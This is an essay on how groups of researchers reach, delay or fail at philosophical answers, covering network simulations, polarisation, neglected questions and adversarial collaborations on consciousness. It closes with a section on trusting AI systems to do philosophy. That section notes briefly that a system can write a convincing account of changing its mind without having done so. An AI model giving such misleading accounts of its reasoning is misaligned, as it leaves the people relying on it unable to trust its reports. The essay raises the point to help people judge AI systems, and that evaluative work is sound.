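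The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. After all four researchers hear both results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, and because working on it produces no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two misleading results was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had heard only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have tested the new treatment again.

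Zollman then ran thousands of simulations with groups of different sizes. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed quickly but settled on the worse treatment more often. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable, because an unlucky run of results misled only a few people at a time.

The history of research on stomach ulcers shows the same danger in a real scientific community. Some researchers had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a prominent specialist, Palmer, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs, but he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the idea for over twenty years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, could not get his results published,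 and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium is the main cause.

The effect appears in a much narrower range of settings than it first seemed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) repeated the simulations with more varied settings. With ten researchers, each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points if the new treatment worked 51% of the time and the old one 50%. The advantage vanished once the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time. With 100 researchers and a tiny difference between the treatments, rings were right 100% of the time and fully connected groups 99.12%. However, the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

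*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) compared a network based on records of real social contacts with invented networks. Groups reached a false consensus only when everyone was connected to everyone, and only on the harder problems. But groups in the network of real contacts reached the correct consensus less often than groups in most of the invented networks.

Restricting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and theories that are nearly equally good. Many philosophical questions loosely resemble that case, but the simulated researchers receive results that favour the better treatment on average, and nobody knows whether philosophical arguments favour true answers in the same way. Someone with a deadline also seldom has time for the slower ring network. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some people keep working on the unpopular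 theory, or setting a standard for how much evidence the group needs before it drops a theory.

A committee can check for premature agreement by counting how many people still work on the rejected answer and how many separate arguments led everyone else to reject it. If a field abandoned an account of death because of one famous paper, the committee should have someone check that paper before treating the field's agreement as many independent opinions.

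### When the two sides stop trusting each other

In Zollman's simulations the whole group ends up agreeing, rightly or wrongly. Real communities often polarise, which means that they split into groups with stable, opposed views even though they could share their evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, give the example of doctors who treat Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some think the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and cause lasting symptoms, and that long courses help. Most think the symptoms have other causes, and point to controlled trials that found no benefit from long courses. Both sides want to help the patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence. The majority regards the minority as quacks and is itself suspected of serving industry.

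The model keeps Zollman's choice between two treatments and changes one thing: people give less weight to evidence from those who disagree with them. Let *d* be the difference between two people's credences, and let *m* measure how quickly distrust grows with that difference. The discount is

*w* = min(1, *m* × *d*)

and the listener's new credence is

new credence = (1 − *w*) × (credence after fully trusting the evidence) + *w* × (old credence)

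O'Connor and Weatherall express this using Jeffrey conditionalisation, a version of Bayes' rule for evidence that may not be genuine, but the result is the same. If *m* is 2, people whose credences differ by 0.5 or more ignore each other completely.

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.6 that the new treatment is better. She tries it on ten patients and it works for seven. Everyone knows that it works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse, so the result multiplies her odds that it is better by 1.5^7 ÷ 1.5^3, or about 5.1. Her credence rises to 0.88. The table shows how hearing the result affects two colleagues when *m* is 2. The first row follows an example in the paper, and the second starts with a slightly more sceptical colleague.

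| Colleague's credence before | After, with full trust | After, with the discount | New gap from the doctor | Weight on her next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0% |

If both colleagues had fully trusted the doctor's results, they would have come to prefer the new treatment at once. With the discount, they become more confident in it, but her confidence rises more, so the gaps grow. If she gets seven successes again, the colleague at 0.45 rises to just over 0.50 and starts testing the treatment himself. The colleague at 0.27 no longer listens to her, so no number of successes she reports will change his mind.

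The sceptic can still learn from someone with an intermediate view. If the colleague at 0.50 also gets seven successes in ten, the sceptic gives that result about half its full weight, and his confidence rises to about 0.48. O'Connor and Weatherall similarly propose having independent researchers review the evidence in the dispute over Lyme disease, since both sides might trust them. A committee can likewise choose a chair, or someone to summarise the arguments, whom both sides might trust.

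Across all the settings tested, about 50% of the simulations ended in polarisation, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. Without the discount, every simulation ended in agreement. Greater distrust left more people with the false belief. When *m* was 1, so that nobody completely ignored anyone else, the groups always agreed eventually but took two or three times as long. If a decision is due soon, that delay could do as much harm as a permanent split.

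In another version, people whose beliefs are far enough apart treat each other's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. The sceptics then become more confident as the evidence against them grows, and polarisation is slightly more common.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often real communities polarise, because they depend on the settings. The count also includes groups in which only one member still disagreed with the rest. The distrust is sometimes sensible. Tobacco companies once paid for misleading research on smoking, and scientists who discounted it did better than those who accepted it. *Scientific Polarization* therefore suggests judging sources by whether their results persistently differ from most other sources' results, which doesn't require comparing their beliefs with one's own. That works for measurements but is hard to apply to philosophical arguments, which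 have no results to compare.

In the model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a wish to fit in with one's neighbours can also produce a stable split, though many of the paper's results change with the model's settings. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), simulated people hold beliefs on several subjects and trust those who agree with them across all the subjects. They divide into factions whose members share a set of opinions, even when the subjects are unrelated.

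A committee can check whether an adviser took her views on different questions from her school. If it can predict her views on free will and the foundations of mathematics from her view on the nature of death, she probably took some of them from her school, unless she can explain how one supports another. The committee can also ask each side for the best argument the other has produced in the past ten years. An adviser who can name only older arguments has probably stopped following the other side's work.

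### How a question comes to be neglected

A question is neglected when it receives much less work than its importance and tractability justify. This can happen because a school thinks it has the answer, because outsiders think nobody could find one, or because those who see the problem can't explain it to funders. In each case people, like the four researchers who gave up on the better treatment, stop producing the arguments that could show they were wrong to stop.

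Dai thinks the first of these happened to metaethics in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Dai traces several of the field's views to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One is that metaethics is solved, while ethics and decision theory remain open. Another is that academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs and philosophical problems are not that hard, so alignment researchers can solve the necessary ones along the way.

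Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008 partly support this account. In them he proposes a definite theory, that when a person says "right", the word refers to a fixed standard made up of everything that person values, most of which they could not list. On this theory, people can be mistaken about what is right, and a drug that made someone want to kill would not make killing right. Yudkowsky leaves open which actions meet the standard, which matches Dai's division between a solved metaethics and an unsolved ethics.

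The posts also show that the theory was hard to follow. When the moral philosopher Toby Ord offered a one-sentence summary, Yudkowsky replied that if a professional like Ord had not understood the theory, then he himself had better try again. If an able and sympathetic reader can't yet restate a theory, it is at an early stage of review. But none of this shows how many later researchers believed the question was closed. Dai gives no survey or count, and many may have neglected the subject because they never thought about it.

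A defender of the 2008 posts said that the posts probably contained errors, but that he or she knew of no better or more accessible foundation and preferred building on them to rehashing the basics forever. Dai answered that it is a bad plan to solve such problems on a deadline and build the answers into AI systems while most professional philosophers think those answers are wrong.

Another respondent told Dai that academic philosophers had struggled because they lacked theoretical computer science, which finally makes their problems tractable. The respondent also argued against separating metaethics from decision theory, because both belong to a single theory of agents. They warned against ignoring real puzzles, but also against being so sceptical that no half-formed idea survives long enough to improve. This is a reasonable defence of working with an unfinished theory, but it doesn't justify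 high confidence in that theory.

Dai's critics also asked what to say to someone who concludes that academic philosophy is too broken to trust. One of them pointed out that "almost everyone is wrong about this" is much easier to establish than "I have worked out the right answer". A wide split among the experts is enough to show that almost all of them are wrong, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, is right. Contempt for the experts is therefore a warning sign when a school uses it to support its own answer.

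In the same discussion, an outsider declared the question hopeless. They argued that translating ethics into computer science removes everything that made people care about it, then said that the hard problems of ethics have no solutions and that working on them is obviously pointless. Somebody replied that this view is itself a position in metaethics. If it is correct, people who work on the subject are wasting their time, but someone has to do metaethics to find out.

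Scholars have declared whole fields hopeless too early. In 1956 the historian Peter Laslett announced that political philosophy was dead, at least for the moment. Fifteen years later John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*, and the field has been active ever since. An outsider who hears that a question is hopeless should ask who last tried to answer it, what method they used, and whether anyone has found a new method since.

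The remaining cause of neglect is illegibility. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Dai calls problems "illegible" if they are crucially important but almost nobody is aware of them. Philosophical questions easily become illegible because funders have to compare proposals, and applicants who want to study these questions can't promise results that a funder could check. Funders therefore choose projects with measurable goals. Few people then specialise in the philosophical questions, so hardly anyone can explain to the next funder why they matter.

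Neglect of this kind is hard to see because no school exists to examine. One way to find it is to take the list of philosophical claims in a decision and write beside each one the names of the people paid to study it. Dai did something similar for AI companies, comparing those without professional philosophers to a company that builds a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Dai knew of only one philosopher at these companies, Amanda Askell, but Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is another, so the informal count was too low. A committee should make its own count before it concludes that nobody is working on a question.

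### What stubborn schools are good for

A community may learn more if some of its members are too confident. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that if everyone works on the most promising theory, nobody develops the others, and one of those may be true.

Suppose ten philosophers are studying two accounts of death, one 70% likely to be right and the other 30%. Anyone who works on the correct account has a 20% chance of finding a decisive argument for it within ten years, independently of the others. If all ten work on the likelier account, the chance that someone succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 62%. If seven work on the likelier account and three on the other, the chance is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^7) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^3), or 70%.

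It is hard to get three people to spend ten years on an account that is probably wrong. Kitcher's solution was to reward them, since a philosopher who shares the credit with two colleagues may gain more from success than one who shares it with nine. Zollman objects that this asks people to pursue theories they believe are false. In his simulations, everyone works on the theory they find most likely, and limited communication keeps their opinions different for long enough to test the alternatives. Stubbornness can have the same effect, because three philosophers convinced of the less likely account will work on it without extra reward.

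This benefit depends on the stubborn people eventually giving way. O'Connor and Weatherall note that the harm in such models comes from people who are too stubborn or who never respond to evidence they distrust. In Zollman's later simulations, either extreme opinions or limited communication could help a group, but groups with both stayed divided and never reached the truth.

Even where stubbornness helps, it makes a school's confidence less useful to anyone else as evidence. The three philosophers help by being sure of their account whether or not it is true, so a committee learns almost nothing from their confidence. Suppose a school would be confident in 95% of the cases where its answer is right and 90% of the cases where it is wrong. A committee that gives the answer a 50% chance of being right should, on learning that the school is confident, raise that only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90),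 or about 51%.

The school's arguments can still be good evidence, and the committee should have someone outside the school assess them. The school's confidence is also stronger evidence if it has a record of abandoning answers that failed. If a school would be confident in 90% of the cases where it is right but only 45% of those where it is wrong, its confidence should raise the committee's own confidence in the school's answer from 50% to 67%.

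## Methods for reaching an answer sooner

A committee with years to spare can fund work meant to answer a question sooner or narrow it, rather than wait for philosophers to agree. Philosophers have tried proving that claims conflict, agreeing to leave a dispute open, testing rival theories together, and improving the methods of philosophy itself.

### Proving that claims conflict

Some proofs show that several attractive claims can't all be true. The best-known ones in ethics come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Governments face such comparisons when a policy on climate, health or families affects how many people will be born.

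The problem became famous through Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a scale measures how good a life is for the person living it, where 100 is excellent and anything above 0 is worth living. Compare three populations:

- A: 1 billion people at 100
- B: 1 billion people at 101 and another 99 billion at 1
- C: 100 billion people at 3

B seems better than A, because the original billion are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because everyone is equally well off and average welfare is 3 instead of 2. It follows that C is better than A, so a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

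One way to avoid it is to deny that B is better than A, since the extra people bring great inequality. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius looked for weaker conditions that would leave fewer ways out. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) uses five, which in plain words are:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
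2. A slight benefit to one person doesn't outweigh giving enough other people excellent lives instead of barely good ones.
3. It is acceptable to make one of the best-off people slightly worse off if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
4. For some number of people with miserable lives, adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
5. For some group of people with excellent lives, adding them is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives and any number of barely good ones.

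Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, violates condition 5 because it ranks a large enough population with barely good lives above any population with excellent ones. The average view violates condition 4 because it can rank adding people in torment above adding people with good lives. If 1 billion people have a welfare of 100, adding a million at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding a billion at 90 lowers it to 95.

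The theorem shows that no theory can meet all five conditions, so the search for one can stop. It also limits how confident anyone can be in the conditions. At least one of them is false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. Their probabilities of being true can then add up to at most 400%, an average of 80%, so someone who is 90% sure of each has made a mistake.

The proof does not determine which condition to give up. It also relies on background assumptions, including that "better than" is transitive, as in the step from A to C, and that a series of slight changes connects any two levels of welfare. Teruji Thomas argues in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) that nobody can take the second assumption for granted. Perhaps no number of slight losses turns an excellent life into a barely good one. If so, all five conditions might be true, and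 the limit of 80% would no longer apply.

For many decisions, the choice between theories makes no difference. If two policies lead to the same number of people, for example, the total and average views rank them the same way. A government can therefore check whether its options would change the size of the population before funding research on the Repugnant Conclusion.

Looking for contradictions suits questions whose competing claims people can state exactly. The 2011 impossibility theorem in population ethics came 27 years after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, although Arrhenius had published an earlier one in 2000. But a committee can find a simple contradiction in an afternoon. For example, a hospital's staff may believe that surgeons must never kill a patient, that a body with a beating heart is alive, and that surgeons may remove this patient's beating heart. Those three beliefs can't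 all be true. The staff still have to decide which to drop, but they'll know not to write a policy that relies on all three.

### Agreeing to leave a dispute open

In 2021 the economist Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They mainly claimed that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate. They thought population ethics had focused too much on avoiding the conclusion and should no longer make this its main aim. They did not claim that the conclusion is true, and they had different reasons for signing. One reason was that people's intuitions about billions of lives may be unreliable. Another was that the impossibility theorems show that every theory has some unwelcome consequence.

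An agreement like this can save time because the parties don't have to agree on an answer. If a government's advisers had rejected the total view only because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the agreement would give them a reason to reconsider it, since the signatures are direct evidence that the view is a serious rival to the others.

The signatures are much weaker evidence that the signatories are right. The statement lists supporters without reporting how many people were asked and refused, so readers can't tell what share agreed. Several signatories had worked together, and their errors are probably correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, 29 people are equivalent to only about 4.4 independent judges. Some of them, including Yew-Kwang Ng and Torbjörn Tännsjö, had defended the Repugnant Conclusion for years, so their signatures add little information. A signature from someone who had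 spent a career trying to avoid that conclusion would be more informative.

A statement could also discourage useful work. A student who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion refutes the total view might choose another topic, even though nobody has answered her argument. Organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the best objections next to the signatures and setting a date to review the agreement.

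A hospital could use the same method on a small scale. Staff who disagree about what death is might all agree that surgeons shouldn't operate without the patient's earlier consent, and they could write that rule immediately. The method works only where the rival views overlap, and they don't overlap on whether to remove a consenting patient's heart.

### Testing rival theories together

When an experiment can test part of a philosophical question, supporters of rival theories can design it together. In this kind of adversarial collaboration, they agree in advance what each side expects to find and what result would count against its theory, and neutral researchers then run the experiment. The best-known recent example compared two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience.

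Separate testing had not settled the matter. Mudrik (2025) describes a finding that researchers' choice of methods predicts which theory their experiment will support, whatever the results.

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), advocated by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Supporters call the sudden burst of activity that begins the broadcast "ignition", and they think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to it.

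The leaders of both theories co-wrote the main report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Of the experiment's 256 participants, 120 lay in scanners that track blood flow in the brain, 102 sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

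Participants watched for a few specified targets among images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forward and appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Everyone could see the images clearly, so neither side could later attribute a missing signal to faint images. In each block of trials, two of the four kinds of image were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate activity due to seeing from activity due to searching.

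Both sides agreed to the predictions, methods and pass marks before the neutral teams collected the data. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, the teams used a third of the data to tune their analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

| Question | What IIT's supporters predicted | What GNWT's supporters predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the front | The front must hold it too | Both areas held information about the kind of image, but only the back clearly held its orientation, and the front added nothing |
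| How long does the activity last? | At the back, for as long as the person sees the image | At the front, in a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, though not for orientation; at the front, a burst at the start but not the predicted one at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the person sees the image | The front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; the main measure didn't support the predicted link to the front, but a later exploratory measure did |

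In the patients with electrodes, the researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain and about 70% using activity at the front, where guessing would give 50%. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 picked up activity that lasted as long as the image did. None of the 655 at the front picked up the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis could detect that pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

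IIT passed the agreed timing test because the lasting pattern had to appear for only one feature of the image. Its most serious failure was the missing synchrony, though the evidence for this was thinner because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the test needed, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. GNWT's worst result was the missing burst when the image disappeared. The participants' experience had plainly changed at that moment, and the theory had no explanation for how the brain registered the change.

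### Whether anyone changed their mind

The neutral researchers gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. IIT's supporters replied that the results fit their overall claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony partly to the shortage of electrodes, and complained that the researchers had relaxed an agreed rule about which electrodes to include. Ferrante and colleagues report similar results under the stricter rule.

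GNWT's supporters also said the results supported their theory. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* emphasises the burst after the image appears and gives its predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds. The *Nature* report gives the window as 300 to 500 milliseconds. Because the predictions were on record, outsiders can see the difference and ask about it.

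Neither response gives up its theory. The clearest public concession was over a bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch made with David Chalmers in 1998, that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that Chalmers was declared the winner after the first results came out. But the bet was about the speed of progress, so losing it gave Koch no reason to abandon IIT. A 2023 preprint of the results, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*, pointed out how hard it is to change people's minds.

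Publicity about those first results also led to a public dispute. On 15 September 2023, 124 scholars, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, posted a letter calling IIT "pseudoscience" (Scientific American, *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*). One signatory explained in PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter* that they were concerned about how some of the theory's supporters repeatedly described it in the press. Chalmers objected, in a post quoted by ScienceAlert, that using the word "pseudoscience" was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". A researcher who had worked under Koch called for scientific and philosophical criticism instead of political criticism (*In defense of scientifically and philosophically (not politically) critiquing neurobiological theories*, Blog of the APA, 2023).

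The letter was meant to exclude a theory by signature, whereas the statement on the Repugnant Conclusion was meant to stop people from excluding one. Signatures are much better suited to the second purpose. Signatures from 29 competent people who take a theory seriously show that it has serious supporters, but signatures from 124 opponents can't show that a theory with able defenders has none.

The contest can still help people who belong to neither school. Suppose an official gives 40% credence to GNWT's account of the front of the brain, and thinks the missing burst is twice as likely if the account is false. Her credence should fall to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 2), or 25%, even if Dehaene's doesn't change. Her credence in GNWT's central idea, that consciousness is a kind of broadcast, should fall less. The experiment tested where and when the broadcast happens in the brain, and supporters could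 revise those details and keep the idea.

### Later contests and their limits

According to Our Narratives' *Consciousness Reconsidered*, the series of contests began with a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, so the *Nature* results took about seven years. More rounds are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop GNWT.

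Another group, INTREPID, formed in late 2020 to compare IIT with two other theories. According to one of these, what people are conscious of changes only when they actively sample the world, for example by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe experiments to test this in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, but were still collecting the data. A pattern of moving dots or lines can make a still object beside it vanish from awareness. The researchers will record some participants' eye movements towards the vanished object and replay them as movements of the picture, so that the participants receive the same visual input without moving their eyes. If the object doesn't reappear sooner when they move their eyes than during the replay, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

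INTREPID may also end with a verdict. The leaders of each theory have registered how confident they are in each prediction, and the group will combine the results using Bayes' rule. A failed prediction will therefore count more against a theory if its leaders were confident in it.

These contests can compare only the theories entered in them. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that other theories share several of the predictions tested in the first contest. A failed prediction can therefore count against a group of theories without showing which one is right. They propose looking for measurements for which the theories predict opposite results. A new measurement doesn't help if no theory makes a prediction about it.

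There are also many theories to test. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that contests taking years and millions of dollars can't cover a field with more than two dozen theories. A 2022 review listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200, as PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports. If each contest took seven years and five ran at a time, testing all 231 possible pairs of the 22 theories would take more than 300 years. Eliminating the loser of each contest would make this quicker, but so far no theory has been eliminated.

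The method works for questions on which competing theories predict different observations. Better theories of consciousness might help the hospital learn whether an unresponsive patient feels anything, but they couldn't settle whether a patient who will never feel anything again is dead, because the surgeon and his critics expect the same observations.

### Working on philosophy's methods

Dai thinks people should put more effort into metaphilosophy, because philosophy has been most useful when it produced methods. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* cites the philosophy of science, logic and decision theory as examples. Dai hopes to understand what people do when they do philosophy at least as well as people now understand what they do in mathematics or science.

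Mathematicians have axioms for set theory that show what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting new data from every explanation a computer could run, with more weight on simpler ones. Dai accepts that both are incomplete but thinks philosophy has nothing comparable.

The historical examples give this argument only moderate support. Euclid proved theorems more than 2,000 years before Gottlob Frege published modern formal logic in 1879, so mathematicians made great progress before anyone could fully explain their method. Statistics supports the argument better. In the 1920s and 1930s Ronald Fisher worked out why experimenters should assign treatments at random, and after the Second World War medical researchers used randomised trials to settle many questions doctors had long argued about.

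An obvious objection is that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so it may be as hard as the questions it is meant to help with. Whether it is worth doing then depends on how many questions would benefit. Suppose a team has probability *p* of answering one question by the deadline if it works on that question directly. If it works on method, it has probability *q* of finding a better method in time, which would raise the chance of answering each of *N* questions by *b*. Working on method produces more answers on average if

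*q* × *b* × *N* > *p*

If the two tasks are equally hard, *q* equals *p*, and the condition becomes *b* × *N* > 1. If a better method would raise each question's chance by 20 percentage points, it has to help with more than five questions. A hospital with one question should never choose this work, because *b* can't be more than 1. A government or foundation facing dozens of philosophical questions might choose it, if the method is ready early enough to use.

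People also need to be able to recognise success. One of Dai's commenters doubted that anyone could know metaphilosophy was solved, and suggested building successively better models of philosophical reasoning. Researchers would compare each model's answers with those of the other models and with human reasoning they hadn't used to build it. If each model's answers remained acceptable by the other models' standards as the models improved, people could become more confident in them. Dai replied that every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would test for this because nobody had noticed those problems yet. Agreement between the models would then be no better evidence than agreement within a school of philosophy.

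Other critics think the term "metaphilosophy" is too broad to guide anyone's work. One argued that Dai's definition of philosophy includes every kind of problem, and that the no free lunch theorem rules out a method that works best on all of them. The theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect general method, but people don't face all possible problems equally often, so a method could still help with the ones they do face.

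Asked for more detail, Dai divides the work into smaller aims. Researchers could look for something that philosophical questions have in common besides the lack of a method, or find explicit methods for some of them. Even if a full account of philosophical reasoning is impossible, researchers could try to understand what people do when they make slow progress on confusing questions. These aims give researchers a place to start, but no way to tell after two years whether the work is going well.

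Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, attempts something more definite. The essay treats philosophical reasoning as a search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are detailed facts, a good high-level concept *H* makes them roughly independent of one another:

P(*L*ᵢ | *H*, all the other facts) ≈ P(*L*ᵢ | *H*)

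Once you know *H*, learning the other details adds little to what you know about *L*ᵢ. Before ventilators, "dead" worked this way. A doctor who knew that a patient was dead learned nothing more about the brain by listening for a heartbeat. Since ventilators, one word no longer summarises the state of both the brain and the circulation. Ruthenis's test therefore shows why the old concept failed and suggests describing the two separately. But it doesn't show which of them matters when surgeons ask whether they may operate. Ruthenis also leaves open how to choose the detailed facts.

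Another critic asked Dai to describe in detail what had gone well in the world and how metaphilosophical competence had contributed. Dai took the question to be about philosophical competence in general and said good examples were hard to find because humans are so bad at philosophy. Dai's examples included the game theory of nuclear deterrence, the influence of economics on government policy, and philosophers' work in setting out questions and plausible answers.

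These examples suggest that careful abstract thinking can be useful, but none shows that studying philosophy's methods helped anyone answer a philosophical question sooner. The critics are right that this remains unproven, though very few people work on metaphilosophy, so the lack of results is only weak evidence that it can't help. A foundation could reasonably fund a few small projects with definite aims, but someone with a decision to make shouldn't count on them.

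### Which method fits which deadline

The times for an impossibility theorem and an adversarial collaboration each come from a single example, and the others are guesses.

| Method | Time needed | Questions it suits | What a committee could get by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking its own claims for conflict | An afternoon | Any question where the committee can write down its claims | A list of beliefs it can't hold together |
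| Proving an impossibility theorem | 16 to 27 years | Questions with conditions precise enough for a proof | Proof that some combination of views is impossible |
| Joint statement | Probably months | Disputes where rival views overlap, or where people have excluded a view too quickly | A rule that several sides accept, or a longer list of options |
| Adversarial collaboration | About seven years | Questions on which theories predict different observations | Evidence for or against some theories, probably without a winner |
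| Metaphilosophy | Unknown, probably decades | Large groups of questions that lack a method | Probably nothing |

The hospital has time only to check its claims and look for a rule all its staff accept. A health ministry that expects to review the legal definition of death in ten years could also commission a joint experiment on consciousness in unresponsive patients. It would have to start almost immediately, and it should decide beforehand which results would lead it to change the law.

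## Whether AI systems can be trusted to do the philosophy

An AI system can write a competent essay on the nature of death in under a minute, so a committee that can't wait for philosophers might use an AI system instead. The committee would then have to decide how much to trust the essay.

Mathematicians have an easier time than philosophers, because they or a proof-checking program can check an AI system's proof without trusting the system. Developers also use automatic checks in training. A system attempts a problem many times, a program picks out the correct attempts, and the developers adjust the system to make similar attempts more likely. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, note that AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks with such feedback, including programming and mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level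 problems with computer-checkable answers, the best AI score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

No program can grade an essay on death, so developers who want to train a system in philosophy need people to rate its essays. The system will learn to produce whatever those people rate highly. If a patient's warm skin sways the raters' judgment about whether the patient is dead, as it may sway the hospital's surgeon, the system will learn to be swayed too.

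### What human ratings leave out

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- A: proposing new ideas, arguments and objections
- B: evaluating the existing ones
- C: changing how one does A and B in response to past arguments

A hospital chaplain thinks of an objection to her own view and judges whether it succeeds. After changing her mind twice, she looks for different kinds of objection and gives less weight to feeling certain.

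Developers can collect plenty of examples of people judging arguments by paying them to rate some. Examples of people coming up with an argument that changes a subject are scarcer, because few ever do. Examples of people changing what they look for in a theory are also hard to collect, because the change happens mostly in their heads. Many of Gettier's readers published new theories of knowledge, but hardly any recorded how his paper had changed what they looked for in one.

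Training a system on B alone and then searching for the arguments it rates highest could select mostly unsound arguments. Suppose the system approves 95% of sound arguments and only 2% of unsound ones, which would probably make it a better judge than anyone on the committee. If another program gives it 1,000 candidate arguments, of which 10 are sound, it will approve about 9.5 sound arguments and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 unsound ones, so about two-thirds of the arguments it approves will be unsound. Dai thinks this shortcut has some chance of working, but sees no basis for confidence that leaving out A and C would be safe, especially in the long run.

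Dai also considers training a system to imitate the whole record of human philosophy and compares this to copying the revising machine by watching its tape. If the machine has an internal state that the observer can't see, a copy could match everything on the tape so far and still later settle on a different answer. Nobody could rule this out without knowing how the original works.

This was in 2019, before today's language models, which learn from whole debates as well as from ratings. In those debates, people propose arguments and sometimes explain why they changed their minds, so the models have some material for A and C. They can propose objections, but it is much harder to tell whether they revise their standards as a good philosopher would, since a system can write a convincing account of changing its mind without having done so.

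### Extending old concepts to new cases

Carlsmith gives a different account of what an AI system would need. He thinks philosophy is central to how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, as doctors had to with "dead" once they had ventilators. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem, called out-of-distribution generalisation, when a trained system receives inputs unlike those it learned from. If developers train a system to be honest, it will eventually encounter cases its training didn't cover, and how it extends the concept of honesty will determine what it does.

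There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. Carlsmith gives the example of whether medical researchers may experiment on pigs. People with different values will disagree about this, and two people who start with the same values may extend them differently. People can still want an AI system to extend their concepts as they would after careful thought. Carlsmith calls extending concepts in this way "human-like philosophy" and accepts that different humans might endorse different versions of it.

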